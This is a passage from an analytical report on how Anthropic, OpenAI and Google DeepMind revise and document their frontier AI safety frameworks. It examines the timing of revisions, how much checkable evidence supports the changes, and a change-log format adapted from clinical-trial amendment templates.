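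His post also preserves a passage from version 2.0 that counted a dramatic acceleration in AI progress if Anthropic had "observed or projected" it. Anthropic later dropped this 2024 idea, then restored it in version 3.1 with the words "observe or expect", on which its November 2026 determination rested. Anthropic recorded neither change in the log.

Outside critics make mistakes too. Stein-Perlman at first accused Anthropic of misreading a rule and calling it ambiguous. The first RSP set a threshold at a success rate of more than 50% on certain autonomous tasks, and Anthropic later treated a set of five such tasks as an early warning below that threshold. A commenter reread the wording and concluded that the 50% applied to a whole class of tasks, of which the five were only a sample. Anthropic had therefore not changed its policy, though the five tasks made a poor early warning, because a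 model that could do exactly half of all such tasks would pass two or fewer of the five half the time. Stein-Perlman apologised and corrected the claim.

The promise to define the next safety level in advance caused a longer dispute. On the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had changed how the levels worked in October 2024. It later added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was approaching the next level, and that the current policy didn't include these.

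Obsolete then had to clarify its article. Anthropic hadn't flagged the change in the version history on its web page, but a redline linked from the same page discussed it. A reader added that it was also in the change log. Anthropic had therefore disclosed the change, but a journalist looking for it had missed the disclosure. Anthropic may also have disclosed the change late. It recorded the promise's removal under version 2.1, in March 2025, but a commenter on Stein-Perlman's post suspected that the promise had already gone in October 2024.

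Obsolete proposed that Anthropic should clearly flag any change important enough to need the Long-Term Benefit Trust's involvement. Anthropic already consults the Trust on changes to the RSP, so this rule would cover all of them. It would be more useful to list every deleted commitment under its own heading, since readers can find new commitments in the current text but have to consult an old version to find deleted ones.

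### Revisions close to a launch or a decision

Companies made some revisions very close to when the old rule would have applied. The table lists the clearest cases. Whether the company could have kept to the old rule matters more than the length of the gap, so the last column gives the best available answer to that question.

| Revision | Nearby event | Could the company have kept to the old rule? |
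|---|---|---|
| RSP 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Anthropic had just finished its evaluations three days late | No, it had already missed the deadline |
| RSP 2.1, 31 March 2025 | First model under ASL-3 came 52 days later | Apparently not, since the policy lacked the tests promised for the next level |
| Preparedness Framework 2, 15 April 2025 | OpenAI released its o3 model the next day | Probably, for the limit on releases |
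| RSP 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Anthropic activated ASL-3 eight days later | Unknown |
| RSP 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Anthropic had said two weeks earlier that it was hard to rule out AI R&D-4 | Yes for Claude Opus 4.6, but with growing difficulty |

Version 2.2 has attracted the most suspicion, because Anthropic narrowed the set of insiders that ASL-3 security has to stop and announced just afterward that it had met the standard.

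Critics inferred that Anthropic had lowered the standard because it couldn't meet it. They saw little reason for the company to change the old text if its security already satisfied it. They also suspected that Anthropic had been breaking its own policy before the revision, because the RSP required ASL-3 protections once the company could no longer rule out that a model needed them. They acknowledged other possibilities, such as that Anthropic might have had temporary measures that met the old standard but were too costly to keep up.

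Another concern was the number of employees the exclusion covers, which outsiders don't know. It applies to staff with access to systems that process model weights. If they are a large share of the technical staff, the change could also weaken protection against criminals outside the company, who often break in by taking over an employee's account.

The innocent explanation is that people read a policy most closely when it is about to apply to them. A security team may give little thought to a footnote about insiders until it has to certify that it meets the standard, and then find that the footnote's requirement is unreasonable. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) supports part of this explanation. The company had begun preparing the protections before any model needed them, because it expected future models to come closer to the threshold. It also said it launched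 Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution, without being sure that the model required it.

This evidence fits the critics' account as well. A company that had been preparing for months would have known by May which requirements it was going to miss. Anthropic had also revised the RSP on 31 March without changing the footnote, so whatever prompted the later change probably became pressing in the following six weeks. Since the board has to approve revisions, Anthropic must have drafted this one some time before 14 May.

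Anthropic could largely settle the question by publishing when it concluded that it couldn't rule out the need for ASL-3, whether its security met the old standard on that date, and how many employees the new text excludes. The log entry includes none of these facts. It also leaves out the coming activation, although "we found this problem while preparing for ASL-3" would have been a natural explanation if true.

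OpenAI's one-day gap is probably less significant, though it looks worse. Two months later, the company was still only approaching its High threshold for biology, so o3 probably didn't need the looser limit on releasing High models. The dropped tests of fine-tuned models are a better reason for suspicion, because dropping them could have saved work on o3. A company also has a good reason to publish a new policy just before a major launch, because it can then assess the new model under that policy from the start.

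The timing of version 3.0 of the RSP is compatible with three explanations for the changes. It came two weeks after Anthropic admitted its difficulty with the lower AI research threshold, which suggests a technical motive. It also came during a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of Anthropic's models, which suggests a political one. Gizmodo noted the coincidence but thought it possible, "maybe even likely", that Anthropic was always going to loosen its restrictions. Anthropic itself cited its rivals and the lack of regulation.

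### What timing can show

Frequent revisions and frequent launches will sometimes coincide by chance. Suppose a company has six major launches or threshold decisions a year, spaced well apart. The eight-day periods before them total 48 days, so a revision on a random date has a 48/365, or 13%, chance of falling in one. Anthropic has revised the RSP eight times. The chance that at least one of eight random dates would fall in such a period is 1 − 0.87⁸, or about 67%, so an eight-day gap somewhere in the history is unremarkable. A one-day gap is less likely to occur by chance, since a revision on a random date has less than a 2% chance of coming the day before one of the six events.

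A company might revise a rule shortly before a launch because it is about to break the rule, as critics suggest, or because it is finally paying attention to it. A short gap between revision and launch is therefore not evidence for either explanation over the other. It does suggest that the company probably knew which model or decision the change would affect, and it means that readers had little time to object.

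The direction of the changes is somewhat more informative. A company that reads its rules closely should find some that are too weak and some that are too strict, while a company trying to avoid a breach would only loosen its rules. The single change in version 2.2 loosened a rule, which slightly supports the critics. Anthropic's overall record is more mixed, since it also tightened its AI research threshold by letting forecasts count, which made the threshold easier to meet.

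A bad motive wouldn't make a change wrong. Anthropic may have been unable to meet the old insider requirement and also have been right that the requirement did little for safety. Readers have to judge the argument for a change separately from the motive. A suspicious date is mainly a reason to ask for better evidence than they would for a revision made at a quiet time.

Companies can also be criticized for leaving a rule unchanged. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as High for cybersecurity but had not revised the Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed the launch broke OpenAI's own safety commitments. If OpenAI had rewritten the relevant passage a week earlier, it might have avoided that accusation but faced the one that critics made against Anthropic.

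OpenAI was more open about Astra. Two weeks after announcing the rewrite, it rated the model Critical under the old text, so outsiders could see how the existing rule applied before OpenAI replaced the rule. Anthropic could have done the same in May 2025 by reporting how its security compared with the old ASL-3 standard before changing the footnote.

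## How often changes are tied to evidence

The three companies name 75 changes across the twelve revisions of their frameworks. They support between three and ten of those changes with evidence a reader can look up.

In the last three rows of the table, the first figure is the strict reading and the second is the generous one.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
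| **Stated changes** | 39 | 19 | 17 | 75 |
| *Main reason* | | | | |
| Argument about a threat model | 7 | 7 | 8 | 22 |
| Clarity | 10 | 7 | 1 | 18 |
| None given | 9 | 0 | 5 | 14 |
| Operational convenience | 8 | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| Experience of running the policy | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Research | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Evaluation result, incident, expert input or legal requirement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Support* | | | | |
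| Checkable evidence | 1 / 4 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 10 |
| Unnamed evidence | 9 / 6 | 3 / 16 | 1 / 7 | 13 / 29 |
| No evidence | 29 / 29 | 16 / 0 | 14 / 7 | 59 / 36 |

Anthropic's total is the 36 changes in its log plus the three elements of version 3.0 that it explained in a post. To justify separating its own plans from industry recommendations, Anthropic pointed to its rivals, which counts as a threat-model argument. It justified the other two elements, the Roadmap and Risk Reports, from experience.

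### Inside the document and outside it

The share with checkable evidence depends on where a reader looks.

| | Logs and notes inside the frameworks | Linked posts and pages included |
|---|---|---|
| Stated changes | 64 | 75 |
| With checkable evidence | 0 to 3 | 3 to 10 |
| Share | 0% to 5% | 4% to 13% |

Excluding the posts, the framework documents contain three possible cases, all OpenAI's, which depend on its two footnotes crediting Meta and Anthropic. The frameworks cite no other source for a change.

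The wider count adds 11 changes that the logs and notes leave out, three from Anthropic and eight from Google DeepMind. Between three and six of the 11 have checkable evidence, a much higher rate than for the changes in the logs and notes. Anthropic also describes its three in the introduction to the RSP, but cites no source there. The wider count also includes the missed deadline that Anthropic disclosed on its web page, which might support the longer evaluation interval.

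Companies write posts about their larger revisions, where they have more room to explain. Sometimes a reader needs both the framework and the post to connect a change to its source. Google DeepMind cited RAND's security report in version 2.0 of its framework but mentioned the change to its security levels only in the announcement.

The highest count excludes two borderline cases. In July 2026 Anthropic began requiring itself to disclose redactions in its Risk Reports, and noted that its previous report already met the standard. Readers can look up that report, but it shows only that Anthropic can follow the rule, not why Anthropic adopted it. The August 2026 Risk Report is also excluded, because it came out after the changes it discusses and the log doesn't link to it. If its passages on the two thresholds revised in May and July gave checkable evidence for both revisions, the highest count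 would be 12 of 75, or 16%.

### Which evidence the companies use

The ten changes that might have checkable evidence rely on a small set of sources:

- RAND's report on protecting model weights supports three.
- Other companies' frameworks support three.
- Anthropic's records of its own work support three.
- A research paper on manipulation supports one.

On the strict reading, the RAND report supports two changes and the manipulation paper supports the third. None of the companies cites a model test as the main reason for a change, although they run such tests for every major release and publish many of the results. Flynn and colleagues described Google DeepMind's approach to emerging risks as "evidence-based". That may well be true of how the company assesses its models, but readers can't see it in most of the changes to its framework.

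Experts are almost as hard to find. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both thank outside specialists, but neither connects their advice to a particular change.

### Tightening and loosening

Companies might give more evidence when they weaken a rule, since critics question those changes. To test this, the next table sorts the 75 changes by direction. A change tightens the framework if it adds a duty, a safeguard or a risk to watch for, and loosens it if it removes or weakens one. Making a capability threshold harder to reach counts as loosening, because fewer models will trigger a response.

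| Direction | Changes | No reason given | Any evidence (strict) | Checkable evidence (strict / generous) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightens | 26 | 8 | 4 | 1 / 5 |
| Loosens | 19 | 0 | 6 | 1 / 2 |
| Neither, mixed or unclear | 30 | 6 | 6 | 1 / 3 |

The companies gave a reason for every loosening they named, but gave none for eight tightenings, all by Anthropic. These include its 2024 governance changes and the Long-Term Benefit Trust's new powers. The companies offered some kind of evidence for about a third of the loosenings and 15% of the tightenings.

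However, the companies don't name the evidence for five of those six loosenings. A source would be most useful when a reader suspects that a company has weakened a rule for its own benefit, but such a reader usually gets only the company's assurance that it learned something.

The pattern also leaves out changes that companies didn't announce. Anthropic widened its exception for reckless rivals, OpenAI dropped its tests of fine-tuned models, and Google DeepMind narrowed the conditions for reassessing an updated model. Each company loosened a rule without giving a reason. Even companies that explain every loosened rule they announce may be leaving out the ones they can't explain.

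Clarifications are harder to classify. At least three of the 18 changes that companies justified as clearer wording plainly tightened or loosened a rule, and several others, including Anthropic's April 2026 revision of its AI research threshold, did both. Another coder could move a few changes between the rows, so the difference between a third and 15% is only suggestive. The finding that so many tightenings came without reasons is more reliable, because most of those changes, such as letting the Trust request an outside review, are hard to classify as anything else.

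### Why the companies can't be ranked

By these figures, Google DeepMind has checkable evidence for 12% to 18% of its changes, OpenAI for 0% to 16%, and Anthropic for 3% to 10%. This does not show that Google DeepMind explains its changes best.

Reclassifying one change would move Google DeepMind's share of changes tied to evidence by about six percentage points, OpenAI's by five and Anthropic's by three. OpenAI's figures all come from a single revision. Google DeepMind's lead comes from one report and one paper, neither of which it gave as a reason for any change in its latest revision.

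The denominators aren't comparable either, because a company can raise its share by leaving out changes it gives no evidence for. Anthropic logs small changes that another company might omit, and each one without evidence lowers its share. If Google DeepMind had also listed the seven further changes found by comparing versions 3.0 and 3.1, without giving evidence for them, its share would fall to between 8% and 13%, which overlaps with Anthropic's.

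Even on the generous reading, the companies give no checkable evidence for 65 of the 75 changes, and no plausible reclassification would bring that number below half.

### The case for short records

One defence of these records is that capability thresholds usually rest on argument, so it would be unreasonable to demand a test result for every change. No experiment can show how much help with a biological weapon is too much, and the companies cite threat models more than anything else. Google DeepMind warns in its framework that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

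But a company can cite sources for the factual premises of its argument. When OpenAI moved nuclear risks to its lower tier, it explained that the expertise needed to build a working weapon is classified and that fissile material and special equipment are hard to obtain. These points are sensible, and public literature on nuclear proliferation covers them at length, but OpenAI cited none of it. Anthropic's argument about insiders in version 2.2 depended on how many employees could steal a model. Google DeepMind removed its Autonomy domain because of threat models that it didn't publish. Each company could have given readers more to check without claiming to have measured the danger.

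Publishing details can also be dangerous. A change record could help the people the framework is meant to stop if it identified exactly which step in making a pathogen a model had learned to help with, or described a gap in the company's security. The nuclear case is again an example, since OpenAI points out that nobody can fully study weapons development outside a classified setting.

This is a strong reason to withhold some evidence, but it applies to only a minority of the changes. It doesn't apply to the interval between evaluations, the format of a report, the removal of the "low" and "medium" levels, or the choice of who approves an outside reviewer. Where it does apply, a company can still disclose that the evidence exists. Anthropic already does something similar in its Risk Reports, where it must disclose each redaction and aims to justify it briefly. It could do the same in a log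 entry by giving the type of test and its date, and stating that it withheld the result for public safety.

Readers would then have to trust that the withheld evidence supports the change. Outside reviewers of a Risk Report can see almost all of it and comment on whether the redactions are reasonable, but nobody has that role for the change log. Anthropic's yearly outside review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that an entry exists without checking whether the stated reason is true.

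The third defence is that the evidence belongs in risk reports, which have room for it. Repeating forty pages of evaluation results in a change log would not help readers. Anthropic's risk reports must cover its threat models, its test results, and how well its safeguards work.

The RSP requires a Risk Report to review changes in Anthropic's safeguards, decisions to use models internally, and changes to the Frontier Safety Roadmap, but it doesn't require a review of changes to the RSP itself. Anthropic discussed its revised thresholds in the August 2026 report, but it could leave them out of the next one without breaking its rules.

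Timing is also a problem. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, so readers had to wait from May until August for more on the novel weapons threshold. Its first Risk Report came with version 3.0, too late to explain any of the changes in the 2024 and 2025 entries. Google DeepMind publishes no equivalent report on its overall risk, and GovAI's review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, suggests that it start. This defence works best as an argument for linking the log to the reports. A company can cite the report section that holds the evidence for a change, and add the citation later if the report isn't ready.

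### The case for fuller records

The main argument for fuller records is that without sources, outsiders can't tell whether a company has learned something or has loosened a rule because it was inconvenient. Version 2.2 of the RSP is the clearest case, because critics and defenders could both read Anthropic's explanation for excluding more insiders as support for their own view. A few dates and figures would have done more to settle the dispute than more argument.

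Fuller explanations can also change reviewers' opinions. GovAI viewed version 3.0, the revision with the longest public explanation, more favorably after studying it more closely, and its reviewers could identify the parts they still disagreed with. A later GovAI reviewer liked most of Google DeepMind's version 3.1 but thought the company could better justify its thresholds.

Citing a source doesn't guarantee that a company has a good reason for a change. The RAND passage Anthropic quoted concerned a higher security level than the main one it was giving up, and Google DeepMind's manipulation paper offers little help in deciding where to set the threshold. But readers could discover both mismatches because the companies identified their sources. When a company cites only "lessons from the field", readers can't check for a similar mismatch.

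The other argument is that later readers may not find the explanations. GovAI's reviewer had studied Google DeepMind's version 3.1 closely but didn't mention the explanation the company had added to an older post, and Obsolete missed Anthropic's disclosure of a dropped promise. If people who write about these frameworks for a living can overlook an explanation, someone tracing a rule five years from now will probably do worse. Web pages also move or disappear, and Anthropic's entire log entry for version 3.0 depends on one link.

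A company that had to produce a study for every edit might delay useful corrections or list fewer of its changes. But citing evidence should take less work than it sounds, because much of the material probably exists already. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the company's framework and makes a recommendation, and the company promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning. Google DeepMind presents an assessment of its framework to its governance bodies. A sentence or two from those documents would improve many change log entries.

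The cases support keeping a short record of each change, with a line for its source. The company would state its reason and then either cite the evidence, disclose that it is withholding some, or say that the change rests on judgement. It makes sense to expect more detail when a change loosens a rule or comes just before a launch. The source line can stay empty for a repaired link or a glossary.

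### How clinical trials report amendments

Before a clinical trial begins, medical researchers write a protocol that sets out whom they will treat, what they will measure and how they will judge success. They often have good reasons to amend it, such as a newly discovered side effect. But a researcher who changes the main measure of success after seeing the results can make a failed drug look effective, much as a developer could move a capability threshold after seeing a model's score.

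The International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, completed a guideline and template for trial protocols in November 2025, known as M11. When the organisation running a trial amends its protocol, the template asks for:

- the main reason, chosen from a set list that includes new safety information, difficulty recruiting participants and errors in the protocol;
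- whether the amendment is likely to have a substantial effect on participants' safety or rights, or on the reliability of the results;
- how many participants have already enrolled;
- a table listing each change, a brief rationale and the section it affects.

Trial protocols give details of earlier amendments in an appendix, so the history stays with the document. Anthropic's log also keeps the history with the document. But none of the three AI companies routinely states how a change affects safety, which section it alters, or which models were in testing at the time. The enrolment figure is especially useful because readers can see from it how far the trial had gone when the rules changed. The equivalent for a developer would be a list of the models it was about to test or release.

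The template also doesn't require evidence, only a brief rationale. In trials, though, an ethics committee or regulator generally has to approve a substantial amendment before it takes effect, and can ask to see the data behind it. No outside body has to approve a change to an AI company's voluntary framework, so outsiders have to do some of that checking from the public record, which is a reason to add a line for sources.

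### One entry rewritten

Anthropic's 2024 entry on how often it evaluates its models is a good one to rewrite because the company published several relevant facts outside the log. The original gives the new interval and the reason for it in two sentences. The version below adapts the trial template, adds a source line and uses only what Anthropic published in its log and on its web page.

| Field | Entry | Missing |
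|---|---|---|
| Version | RSP 2.0, effective 15 October 2024 | Section changed |
| Change | Comprehensive tests are due after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power combined with better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements made after initial training. The time limit was three months. | Why six months and not four or five |
| Main reason | Experience: the three-month limit forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive ones and better methods. | How many rounds of testing this describes |
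| Source | The latest evaluations finished three days late. Anthropic believes the extra time improved them. | The evaluations concerned, and results before and after the delay |
| Other relevant facts | Some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers. | Whether the deadline caused this |
| Effect on safety | Loosens the rule. Improvements could go three months longer without full testing, unless the increase in compute triggers it sooner. | Anthropic's estimate of the added risk |
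| Models affected | None named | Models in testing or close to release |

The line on missing techniques might be the best available evidence for the change. If teams had skipped basic methods because they were short of time, that would show the deadline was harming the tests. Anthropic disclosed the missing techniques on the same web page as the missed deadline but didn't connect the two, and it wrote that the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low.

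Anthropic could have filled in most of the last column when it wrote the entry. The names of unreleased models might be commercially sensitive, but the section number, the number of testing rounds and the reason for choosing six months would not help an attacker. If the company was relying on its staff's judgement rather than a comparison of results, it could have said so in the source line, and readers could have taken that into account when judging the longer interval.
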